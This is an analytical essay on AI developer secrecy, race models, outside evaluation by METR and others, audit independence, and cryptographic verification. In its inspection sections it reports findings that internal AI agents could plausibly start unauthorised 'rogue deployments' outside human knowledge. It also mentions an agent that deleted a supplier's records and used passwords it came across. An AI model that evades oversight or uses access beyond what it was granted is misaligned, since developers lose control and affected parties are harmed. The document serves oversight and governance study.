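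Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good if it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and governance. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. His serious worry is about sharing science and source code, mainly near the end of the race, because whatever a developer publishes early will have spread by then anyway. He also grants that sharing makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI to itself.

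### What the nuclear spies achieved

People often reply that secrets leak anyway, and the best-known test of this claim is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what this history might teach AI developers, reports that fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were Soviet spies, yet they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first test in August 1949.

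The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying. Another historian, Michael Gordin, questions whether the spies saved them any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received.

The United States also gave a lot away deliberately when it released the Smyth Report, an official history of the project, five days after bombing Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was content to publish the outline as long as the advanced technical details stayed secret. His critics thought the outline alone would save the Soviets time, and Gordin believes they were more right than wrong. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve. Cutting the technical passages from a document therefore doesn't always make it harmless.

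Perfect secrecy might therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb by two or three years. That could have mattered a great deal, since Stalin backed North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he thought his new bomb would deter the Americans. In AI, where open models are only months behind the best closed ones, even a delay of a few weeks could matter.

AI secrets are in some ways easier to steal than government secrets, since private companies have nothing like the government's system of security clearances. But a good laboratory also depends partly on its researchers' sense of which experiments are worth running, which a spy can't copy from documents. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, judges it very likely that Chinese intelligence services are targeting American AI laboratories.

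If foreign spies can read a developer's secrets but legislators at home can't, secrecy has failed at its main purpose and still prevents accountability. The Manhattan Project came close to this. Groves was particularly worried that Congress would discover its enormous budget and cut off funding, and the essay argues that its leaders put avoiding political oversight ahead of preventing espionage.

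None of this means developers might as well publish everything. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the excuse, sometimes given by researchers, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing, since every group could say this.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival may not need spies to learn from a developer's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using the answers to improve their own models.

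This is distillation, the method that Amodei credits with much of China's progress. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accepts that the method is generally legitimate and that developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic complained that the three had broken its terms of service and its rules on which regions may use Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that the line between such conduct and standard industry practice is blurred.

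The dispute had reached the US government by July. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, regarded Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. The article describes the officials' allegations as still unproven. Advocates of open models fear that rules against distillation would restrict models that developers had built independently.

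If Anthropic is right, a company that keeps all its research secret can still lose part of its lead by selling access to its model. A rival that distils the model gets some of its abilities without learning how the company produced them, so it may have to distil again whenever the original improves. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, so secrecy works best for models that a developer keeps for internal use, which are also the models that outsiders already know least about.

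### Safety research that stays inside

Developers that keep their research secret may also keep quiet about safety methods and mistakes that others could learn from. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former staff, gives some evidence of this. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company doesn't publish most of its safety work, though Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it does publish most of its work on threats to human survival. The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

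According to the essay, most unpublished safety work probably has a dull explanation, such as a lack of time to write it up. But companies also have reasons to withhold it. Being the only safe supplier would help sales, and a paper about an unsolved problem is bad publicity. Researchers who interviewed people in the self-driving car industry found that companies withhold crash data partly for competitive reasons. If one company discovers that its cars misjudge cyclists at dusk and says nothing, the others may have to find out from their own accidents.

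Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice mistakes. Bostrom suggests that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. They soon find out if a model can't do a task, but they may get no such feedback about a hidden flaw. Outside criticism might therefore improve safety more than it improves performance.

Some safety research should stay private. Instructions for getting past the safeguards of a model already on sale would mostly help people who want to misuse it, and some safety techniques also make models more capable. These are reasons to check each piece of research before publishing it, not to keep all of it secret.

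### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the worry about close races as a small mathematical model. The model allows any number of developers, but two are enough to show how it works.

Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the higher score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The loser doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

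Suppose both developers know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful the runner-up will overtake it. The runner-up has two options:

- It can stay behind. The leader then succeeds with probability s, so the runner-up can expect s(1 − e).
- It can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − d. It then wins, and can expect almost s − d.

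Overtaking pays only if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at exactly d/e, or at 1 if d/e is more than 1:

s = min(1, d/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
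| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it stays behind and just under 0.2 if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up could expect 0.25 from staying behind and almost 0.3 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

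A leak of algorithmic secrets that cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the risk from 60% to 80% at the lower level of enmity. Nobody knows how to measure a real developer's lead or enmity on this scale, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The relationships between lead, enmity and risk are more useful. A leak does no harm if the remaining lead, d, is at least as large as the enmity, e, because the leader still has enough margin to be completely safe. Otherwise, the risk depends only on the ratio of d to e, so halving the enmity reduces it as much as doubling the lead.

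### When knowing more makes things worse

Publishing test results might not help a rival build anything, but it would tell the rival where it stands. Armstrong and colleagues examined this effect separately. They drew each developer's capability at random from a range between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. They then compared three situations: nobody knows any capabilities, including their own; each developer knows only its own; and everyone knows everyone's. For two developers, their formulas give these average risks of disaster:

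| Range (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A race between two developers is safest when neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each then has an even chance of winning, and a small cut in safety barely improves that chance. A developer that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both are weak. If everything is public, the developers cut corners whenever they are close in capability, even if both are strong.

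The paper's abstract overstates the results when it says that danger increases the more the teams know about each other and themselves. In the bottom row, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, and Armstrong and colleagues say in the paper that this can happen when enmity and μ are both low. Today's developers also test their own systems constantly, so complete ignorance isn't an option. They can choose only between private and public knowledge, and neither is safer in general in the model.

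Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. Precautions don't always slow a developer down, since an AI system that no longer cheats on its tasks is safer and more useful. A country that expected to lose might also try sanctions or sabotage, which the model leaves out.

More seriously, a large lead makes the leader careful only if it knows it is ahead. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI with the first Soviet nuclear test, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive samples. A new training method leaves no such trace. A leader that can't see its rivals' progress may assume they are close and hurry. In that case, disclosing capabilities could make the leader act more safely.

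### Adding luck to the race

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the developer with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for a race between two states. If one state's score exceeds the other's by g, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × g))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. Suppose g is 0.2. If m is 1, the state ahead wins 55% of the time, so the race is close to a coin toss. If m is 10, it wins 88% of the time. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety approaches the same formula, min(1, d/e).

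Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reached about 6, and riskier above that. In a less decisive race, where luck matters more, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and this outweighs the extra danger when they learn they are close.

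They expect m to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when researchers are improving one they already understand. In 2023 they warned against hype about language models, since experts thought transformative AI was decades away. Frontier developers have since made rapid progress by improving methods they already had, which looks more like a decisive race. That makes publishing exact capabilities riskier than it would have been a few years ago.

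Emery-Xu and colleagues support their model with Cold War examples, which are less convincing than the mathematics. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. But the United States still built up to more than 1,000 by 1965, so ignorance of the Soviet stock can't explain most of the build-up.

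In the model, the race becomes more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. This assumption seems realistic for AI, because a developer that comes second will probably use its system anyway.

A narrower gap can sometimes be safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a related model by Stafford and others, a wide gap is riskier than a narrow one when enmity is high. A state far behind a bitter rival may gamble on an unsafe technology because it has no other chance of winning. In a later version, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the laggard's behaviour also depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. A leak that helped a desperate rival catch up could therefore reduce the danger in some cases.

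### Agreements that both sides can check

In all these race models, the rivals can't make a deal. Armstrong and colleagues mention that coordination could help teams avoid a race to the bottom, and add in a footnote that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust this requires.

Their model can show how much an agreement would benefit both teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, so it can expect 0.4 and the runner-up 0.2. If they agree that both will take full precautions and the leader will finish first, the leader can expect 1 and the runner-up 0.5.

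The runner-up still has a reason to cheat. By secretly lowering its safety to just under 0.8, it would win and could expect almost 0.8. If the leader noticed in time, it would lower its own safety too, and they would be back in the original race, where the runner-up can expect only 0.2. Cheating therefore benefits the runner-up only if it can hide what it has done.

For such a deal, rivals need to see each other's precautions but not their methods. A developer could let others check whether it had run the promised tests or started a large training run, without explaining how it trains its models. The checks would also have to be frequent, because a yearly report would come too late if the runner-up could cheat and win within a few months.

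If enmity is 1, the agreement offers the runner-up nothing, since it gets 0 even when the leader succeeds safely. The leader would have to give it something. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of winning are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

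Bostrom similarly thinks that rivals will cooperate more easily if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins. But he points out that a promise of openness isn't a credible commitment if the developer can reverse it. OpenAI's retreat from its early openness gives rivals good reason to doubt such promises.

Stolen knowledge can instead reduce trust. In 1946 the discovery that the physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviets may have reduced the chances of putting nuclear weapons under international control, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. In the race model, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. A theft that halves the lead and raises enmity to 1 cuts safety to 0.1. If the leader instead shares the same knowledge as part of a deal, and enmity falls to 0.2, safety rises to 0.5 even though the lead has halved.

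## Inspection in confidence by outside evaluators

A deal between rival developers would need somebody to check that both were taking the promised precautions, without revealing either company's methods to the other. Confidential inspection could do this. Selected outsiders see information that the public can't, and publish only their conclusions or a redacted report. This leaks fewer secrets than public disclosure would, but the public has to trust the inspectors.

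Readers have to trust an inspector more if she publishes only her conclusions and not her evidence. Suppose she spends a month at the developer whose agent deleted the supplier's records, and reports that the company's agents can no longer use passwords they come across. If she also publishes the test logs, a reader may notice that every test put the password in a text file, though an agent might also find one in an email. Without the logs, the reader has to assume that she asked for the right files, received them, understood them and felt free to write what she thought.

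METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, inspected frontier developers several times in 2026, on terms that changed a good deal over the year.

### Four companies that could leave quietly

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first of these exercises, which ran from February 16 to March 16. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make the deployment very hard to shut down.

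Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public facts could be published, METR wrote the public report.

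No company could veto that report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, but only as notice, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. Any company could still drop out silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. The four named companies stayed, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth started and then left because it disliked what METR was finding.

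The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers were not told that some interesting details had been removed. METR acknowledges other compromises too. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although many customers and legislators would have liked to know which of the four was the most careless.

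According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment from companies for these assessments, though they give it access to models and free use of them. Its money comes from donors, who had pledged about $71 million in the six months to August. Developers can still decline to invite METR back, and METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with them.

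### What an inspector might leak

Each outsider who learns a secret adds to the risk of a leak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to closely restricted. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

METR has nevertheless attracted attackers. In August it reported two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, somebody stole a key for using public models, and in the other, somebody systematically probed its public-facing computers. METR believes that neither exposed sensitive information. It is a more attractive target than its size suggests because it holds the secrets of four competing developers.

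Developers also worry about the inspectors themselves. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes two precautions under discussion in early October. Company employees might watch the inspectors at work, and an inspector based at one developer might be barred from working at another at the same time.

The first precaution would do a lot of harm, because an engineer is unlikely to criticise her employer while a colleague takes notes. OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher who was METR's main contact gives her another reason to be careful. METR has proposed private staff interviews instead. The rule against working at two companies at once is more reasonable, but it would require more inspectors, who are scarce. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers despite its new funding,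 according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

### Desks inside the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But two unnamed people told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions.

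On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them in public without revealing what they cover.

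METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. In the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. Anthropic says it needs approval rights over new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. That is understandable, but it gives the least freedom to evaluators the company doesn't know yet, and critics are more likely than friends to be unknown to it.

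OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, argues that the agreements fall short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but an engineer's warning might reach the public only as a note that the company declined to confirm something.

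| Inspection in 2026 | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can say about removals |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers, February to March | Any non-public information about itself | METR mentioned those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic on research speed, August to October | Any non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether the findings depended on them |
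| METR at Anthropic with employee-level access, announced in October | Narrowly defined categories | METR can dispute them publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the resident inspectors at large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Both arrangements place inspectors inside the company. But a bank examiner has a legal right to the bank's records and can start a process that ends in a fine, whereas METR has access because Anthropic invited it, and the most it can do is publish. In Bovens's terms, METR supplies facts, but somebody else has to provide the forum that judges Anthropic's conduct.

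### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

In its most important inspection so far, METR examined how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than anyone has planned for.

The work lasted about 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR had test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject especially well met often with its team and spent a lot of time collecting data. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

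METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It thinks most of the current acceleration probably comes from Anthropic's use of AI. Part of the evidence is a combined measure of test scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). These figures appear in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length.

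METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version includes a table showing which key evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

One piece of evidence that was made public suggests that the rest may need a lot of interpretation. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the overall pace of progress had only about doubled. The staff may have exaggerated, or AI may speed up tasks that weren't holding the research back. Readers would need the underlying data to choose between these explanations.

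METR acknowledges this problem in the text that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore can't assess that evidence, reconcile it with other evidence or reach its own conclusions. METR thinks people have to rely on its judgement far more than they should for a question this important.

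This matters most for the forecast, in which METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. A specialist in chips or training data might spot a limit that METR missed, but Anthropic redacted the analysis she would need.

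Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

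This is a good reason to hide training methods, which could save a rival considerable time. It is a weaker reason to hide summary figures, and outsiders can't tell how much of the removed material was methods and how much was figures. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason for secrecy in addition to its safety argument. Neither would stop it from showing the full report to a government body that could keep it confidential. The blogger thezvi backs the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

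The published conclusion may have had some effect even though the evidence stayed confidential. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report, Anthropic seemed to have crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after publication, Anthropic made a disclosure about the threshold in its share-sale filing. The company had already been planning a report on the subject, so METR may not have caused the disclosure.

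### What the August risk report left out

In August Anthropic had published its own account of the same subject in a 186-page risk report covering February to July. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy to measure further progress, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster but did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of research, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported.

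METR reviewed this part of the risk report and found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. It published the review on the same day as its own assessment. Part of the difference comes from the unreleased models. According to thezvi, adding the newest internal models raises the estimated growth in test scores from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old rate. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its usual pace.

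Anthropic's statement does not directly contradict METR's estimate, because METR compared progress now with progress in the past, while Anthropic compared research with AI to the same research without it. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed. Without AI, progress would be 1.4 times the old rate, so AI multiplies the speed by 2 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.4. A company could then truthfully say that AI had not doubled its speed, even though its models were improving twice as fast as before. A reader of the public report would easily miss this difference.

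METR had also criticised the previous edition, published in February. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 8, 2026), METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the level of risk. The section also drew heavily on evidence that Anthropic summarised but did not publish, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. METR has kept a fair amount of independence, since it publishes reviews like these even though it needs access from Anthropic.

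### Four levels of assurance

These inspections differ so much that a reader learns very little from the word "audited". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common scale. Its many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo, who know the work well and would also gain from more demand for it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of one system that relies heavily on what the company provides, and it was about the best anyone was doing in January 2026. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation, including internal deployment. AAL-4 is continuous checking that could rule out any significant deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the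 leading companies. They say nobody can yet carry out AAL-3 or AAL-4.

METR's assessment of research speed seems closer to AAL-2 in its level of access. But it covered only one question, and much of the data came from the company, so it could hardly rule out deception.

Auditors under this scheme would see the insides of models, training processes, how computing power is allocated and records of how managers made safety decisions. They would also interview staff. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the team might read documents at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system might summarise files that no auditor could see directly. Relying on AI summaries would bring back the original problem of trust, since auditors would have to trust the AI and whoever set it up. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board,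 and sometimes regulators, would get the full one.

An audit would also expire when its assumptions stopped being true. Some parts of the system would need automatic monitoring between the main audits, and a new model or a serious incident would prompt another review. Anthropic's August report gives a good reason for this. The company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. A yearly audit could have come just before the gap opened and missed almost all of it.

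To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, give them standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for lenient terms, and make people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. They also want to see work on ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit, which is an old problem in finance.

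### Auditors who depend on the client

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and had staff working permanently at its Houston headquarters. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and after the trouble became public its staff destroyed Enron documents. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The auditors' presence, access and expertise were not enough to prevent this.

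Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a public board to inspect auditors, banned them from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made the lead partners rotate. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a committee of directors now does this instead of the managers. A few years later, credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest, because banks paid them to rate the securities the banks wanted to sell. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

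Capture can make an auditor's clean reports much less informative without changing how they look, even if nobody takes a bribe. Suppose 20 of 100 developers are unsafe, and a good auditor clears 76 of the 80 safe ones and 2 of the unsafe ones. One clean report in 39 is then wrong. If a captured auditor clears the same 76 safe developers but 12 of the unsafe ones, about one in seven is wrong.

The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Under the old system,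 auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

Regulators could copy much of this for AI. A public body could collect fees from developers and assign the auditors, and a second team could recheck a sample of their findings. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified auditors. Long waiting periods between jobs would make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them by working for a developer. Barnes, for example, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind.

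But changing who pays would not help METR much, because it already takes no fee. It depends on the developers for access. An audit law like the one in Illinois helps somewhat, because it forces a developer to hire an auditor. METR would be in a much stronger position if the law also gave it the right to enter, see specified records and return the next year, however critical its last report was.

### Proving that nobody changed the report

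Cryptography can reduce the need for trust in a few ways. The simplest tool is a commitment, which lets a developer or an evaluator keep a document secret now and prove later that nobody has altered it.

A commitment can use a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The string works like a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. METR and Anthropic could use it for a confidential report as follows:

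1. METR finishes the full report and adds a long random number to the end of the file.
2. METR computes the file's fingerprint and publishes it in a dated register that neither organisation controls. Both keep a copy of the file.
3. Two years later, a court or a congressional committee obtains the report from Anthropic.
4. The committee's staff compute the fingerprint of the file they received. If it matches the published one, they have the original report. If it doesn't, somebody has changed it.

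The random number prevents guessing. If the secret file contained only the sentence "the speed-up is 2.1", a rival could compute the fingerprints for 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and so on until one matched. With a long random number in the file, there are too many possibilities to try.

METR could also fingerprint each of the 100 pages separately, with a different random number for each, and publish one fingerprint of the list of page fingerprints. Anthropic could later release page 37 along with its random number and the list, and anyone could check that the page belonged to the original report while the other 99 pages stayed secret.

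The same method could help the supplier whose customer records disappeared. If the developer published a fingerprint of its agents' logs every night, it couldn't rewrite Tuesday's log undetected after the supplier complained on Friday.

A false report has a fingerprint too, so publishing the fingerprint doesn't show that the report is true. A dishonest developer could write ten versions of a report with different results, publish all ten fingerprints, and later produce whichever version suited it. To prevent this, the register would have to accept only one fingerprint for each report. Somebody also needs the power to make the developer hand over the report, because the fingerprint doesn't reveal what it says.

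### Sealed chips and zero-knowledge proofs

Secure hardware could let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights. Some processors have a sealed area whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner. The developer would load the encrypted weights, and the evaluator would load encrypted test questions. The chip would decrypt both inside the sealed area, run the test and release only the score. It would also sign a statement giving the fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the testing program. This would prevent the developer from training its model on the questions and the evaluator from leaking the weights.

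Nvidia has sold AI chips with a feature of this kind since the H100. The main weakness is that the developer usually controls the building. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from secure processors made by Intel and AMD. A cheat could use such a key to forge the signed statement. Cameras, tamper-evident seals or an inspector in the room would make this harder.

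A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds two balls that look identical to her, and a developer says they are different colours. She puts them behind her back, decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the developer whether she did. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. After ten correct answers she can be fairly sure that the colours differ, but she doesn't know which ball is which colour.

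Mathematical versions can prove facts about files. A developer that had committed to its training records could prove that the recorded operations total less than 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law, without revealing how many operations each experiment used. It could also prove that a committed set of weights produced a particular answer, but this takes much more computation. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented a system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. Frontier models are much larger, and a serious test involves thousands of long answers.

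Neither method can show that the developer declared everything. Even a perfect proof about one set of training records cannot rule out a second set, and a test of one model gives no information about a more capable, undeclared one.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Arms inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, each needs to know that the other is dismantling real ones, but neither will let foreigners study its designs. A measurement that convinces inspectors a warhead is real could also reveal how to build one.

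One approach puts a radiation detector behind an "information barrier", electronics that analyse the reading and show only a green or a red light. Britain and Norway began building and testing such a device together in 2007. The host country has to trust that the box isn't storing the measurements, while the inspectors have to trust that it doesn't contain a hidden switch that turns the light green. Whichever side supplies the box, the other side will worry about it, and the same is true of a sealed AI chip.

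In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without measuring its secret design. Neutrons pass through the object into a set of simple detectors behind it. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. Suppose the agreed total is 1,000, and a genuine warhead lets 400 neutrons through to a certain detector. The host loads that detector with 600. If the object is genuine, the inspector reads about 1,000 there and at every other position, and learns nothing about the design. If it is a fake that lets 700 neutrons through to that detector, she reads about 1,300.

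The host could cheat by loading 300 for the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors in advance, and the inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the object and which behind a reference warhead she already trusts. If she puts the doctored set behind the reference, it reads 700 and exposes the fraud. A cheating host has an even chance of escaping detection in one test, and a 1 in 32 chance of escaping it in all of five tests. A team at Princeton tested the basic method in 2016 on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

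The inspector still needs a reference warhead. She could pick one at random from a missile on duty, because a country is unlikely to rely on fakes for its own defence. An AI inspector could similarly choose, without notice, a model that staff are using for real work and compare its fingerprint with that of the model she tested. But a developer can copy weights far more easily than a country can build a warhead, so the inspector would have to repeat this check often.

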